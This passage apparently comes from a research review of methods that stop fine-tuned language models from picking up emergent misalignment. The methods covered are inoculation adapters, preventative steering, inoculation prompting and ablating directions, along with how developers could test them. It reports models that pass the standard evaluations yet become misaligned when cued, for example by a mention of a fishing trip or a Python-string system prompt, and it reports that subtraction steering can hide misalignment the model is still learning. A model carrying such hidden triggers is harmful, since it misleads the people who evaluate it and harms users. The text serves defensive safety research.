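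Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering, inoculation prompting (described below), and a KL penalty on neutral text. On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. Two variants with trainable gates, which control how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. Concept ablation and the KL penalty gave worse trade-offs between suppressing unwanted traits and keeping wanted ones on average.

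The ranking is uncertain because results varied greatly between setups. The confidence intervals for the averages are so wide that Riché and colleagues decline to say how large the improvement is. For the misalignment setups, the intervals within each setup are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if ten answers to the same question were independent. On the other hand, the comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because the researchers picked the best of three versions for prompting and steering in each misalignment setup but trained only one basic adapter per setup.

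Good controls show that the adapter's content matters. A frozen random adapter of the same length made almost no difference. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, but it suppressed the unwanted one much less than the right adapter did.

None of this shows that the traits are low rank, because the adapters had rank 32 in every matrix they changed and could supply far more than one direction. Their advantage over a steering vector could come from the extra directions, from acting in many layers, or from supplying the trait more strongly.

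### When steering away makes misalignment worse

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction, rather than adding it, while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% without steering to about 50%, even though subtracting the direction pushes the model away from misalignment at every step. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in each of three training seeds. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

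Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the push. Suppose the original model's states have a component of 0 along the misalignment direction r, and the medical data are easiest to fit when that component is 10. Ordinary training teaches the model to produce the full 10. If the developer adds 6r during training, the model has to learn only 4, which remains after the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 6r, the model has to learn 16 to reach 10, and all 16 remain. The same reasoning explains why the sign matters in preventative steering.

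In one seed, misalignment rose with how strongly the direction was subtracted, which fits this account. It went from 24.0% with no subtraction to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength, or about 14 points per step. Drake and Eberstadt also steered toward the direction while training on code, and this produced no more misalignment than random steering. The account predicts this too, because the model does not need to learn what the steering already supplies.

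They conclude that removing the direction works for insecure code but can backfire for openly harmful data such as medical advice. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because it subtracted a fixed vector, which is a different operation from ablation. In the example, ablation deletes whatever the model writes along r, so writing 16 would help no more than writing 4, and training has to fit the data some other way. Nadaf points out that the sign of the effect can depend on the operation, and Nadaf's own ablation during training on harmful advice lowered misalignment to zero. The two studies also differ in model size and training method, so settling this requires trying both operations on the same medical fine-tune.

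Subtracting the vector during training can double the misalignment while looking to developers like a safeguard. The subtraction hides some of the misalignment that the weights are learning.

### Inoculation prompting and what it leaves behind

Inoculation prompting absorbs a trait without any assumption about rank. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behavior or explains it, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced the method separately in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt used it on the same kind of insecure-code fine-tune as in their single-direction experiment, presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, compared with 1.6% when they blocked the single direction.

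The prompt also reduced the narrow behavior. Insecure code fell from about 28% to 10% of the code the model wrote, though more of that code was coherent. A prompt can change the model's activations in any number of directions and layers, and the developer doesn't have to find them. The prompt's success is therefore not evidence for or against low rank, but direction-based methods should have to outperform it.

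A model trained with such fixes may still misbehave when a prompt has something in common with its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three of these fixes in *Conditional misalignment* (2026): mixing harmful data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

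Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Coding cues could also still bring out misalignment after later training on 10,000 harmless examples.

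After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself brings the misalignment back, and harmless prompts with a similar form can too, even ones with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. The size of the problem varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under the test prompts, in line with the low rate in the original study.

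*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which bring back more of the suppressed behavior produce hidden states closer to those from the inoculation prompt. A developer could use this similarity to choose test prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests one possible repair, which is to train the inoculated model further so that it answers well even with the inoculation prompt restored.

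O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental cues by inventing a new token that marks a context where bad behavior is allowed. They taught a 120-billion-parameter model the token's meaning, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. When the token was absent from the prompt, the average rate of broad misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that saw the token but never learned its meaning. But prompts similar to those from training still raised misalignment, and the method did not reliably help 30- and 550-billion-parameter models. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall.

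Inoculation adapters have an advantage here because the developer discards the part that supplied the trait, so users can't restore that part with a prompt. In three setups where inoculation prompting left such triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new ones with the basic adapter, and neither did an automated search for harmful prompts. The gated variants left some, so discarding an adapter doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights have no triggers.

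### How a developer could tell that a misbehavior is compact enough

The most useful test would be to train on the same data several times, blocking 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions, and measure both the misbehavior and a harmless skill the model learns from that data. If the misbehavior depends on only a few directions, blocking those few should reduce it to the level of a model fine-tuned on clean data, while the skill stays about the same. Blocking the same number of directions for unrelated traits should not remove the misbehavior.

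A low rate of misbehavior after a normal amount of training doesn't show that the block will hold, because the model may later learn to misbehave through other directions. The developer should therefore keep training well past the point where an unblocked model becomes misaligned, then search the blocked model again for directions that cause the misbehavior. If this search finds new directions that training has begun to use, as in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, the original set was too small. If more keep appearing after the new ones are blocked, a fixed list of directions is the wrong defense. The evaluation should also include prompts that resemble the training data, since a model can pass the standard questions but fail when a question mentions a topic from that data, such as fish.

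The equivalent test for absorbing is to vary the rank of the frozen adapter, adjusting each adapter's strength until all of them produce the unwanted trait equally often while attached. If a rank-1 adapter then prevents the model from learning the trait as well as a rank-32 adapter does, a few directions per matrix are enough to supply the trait. If suppression keeps improving with rank, the developer needs the larger adapter. That adapter can still work well, but its success is no reason to expect that subtracting one direction later would also work.
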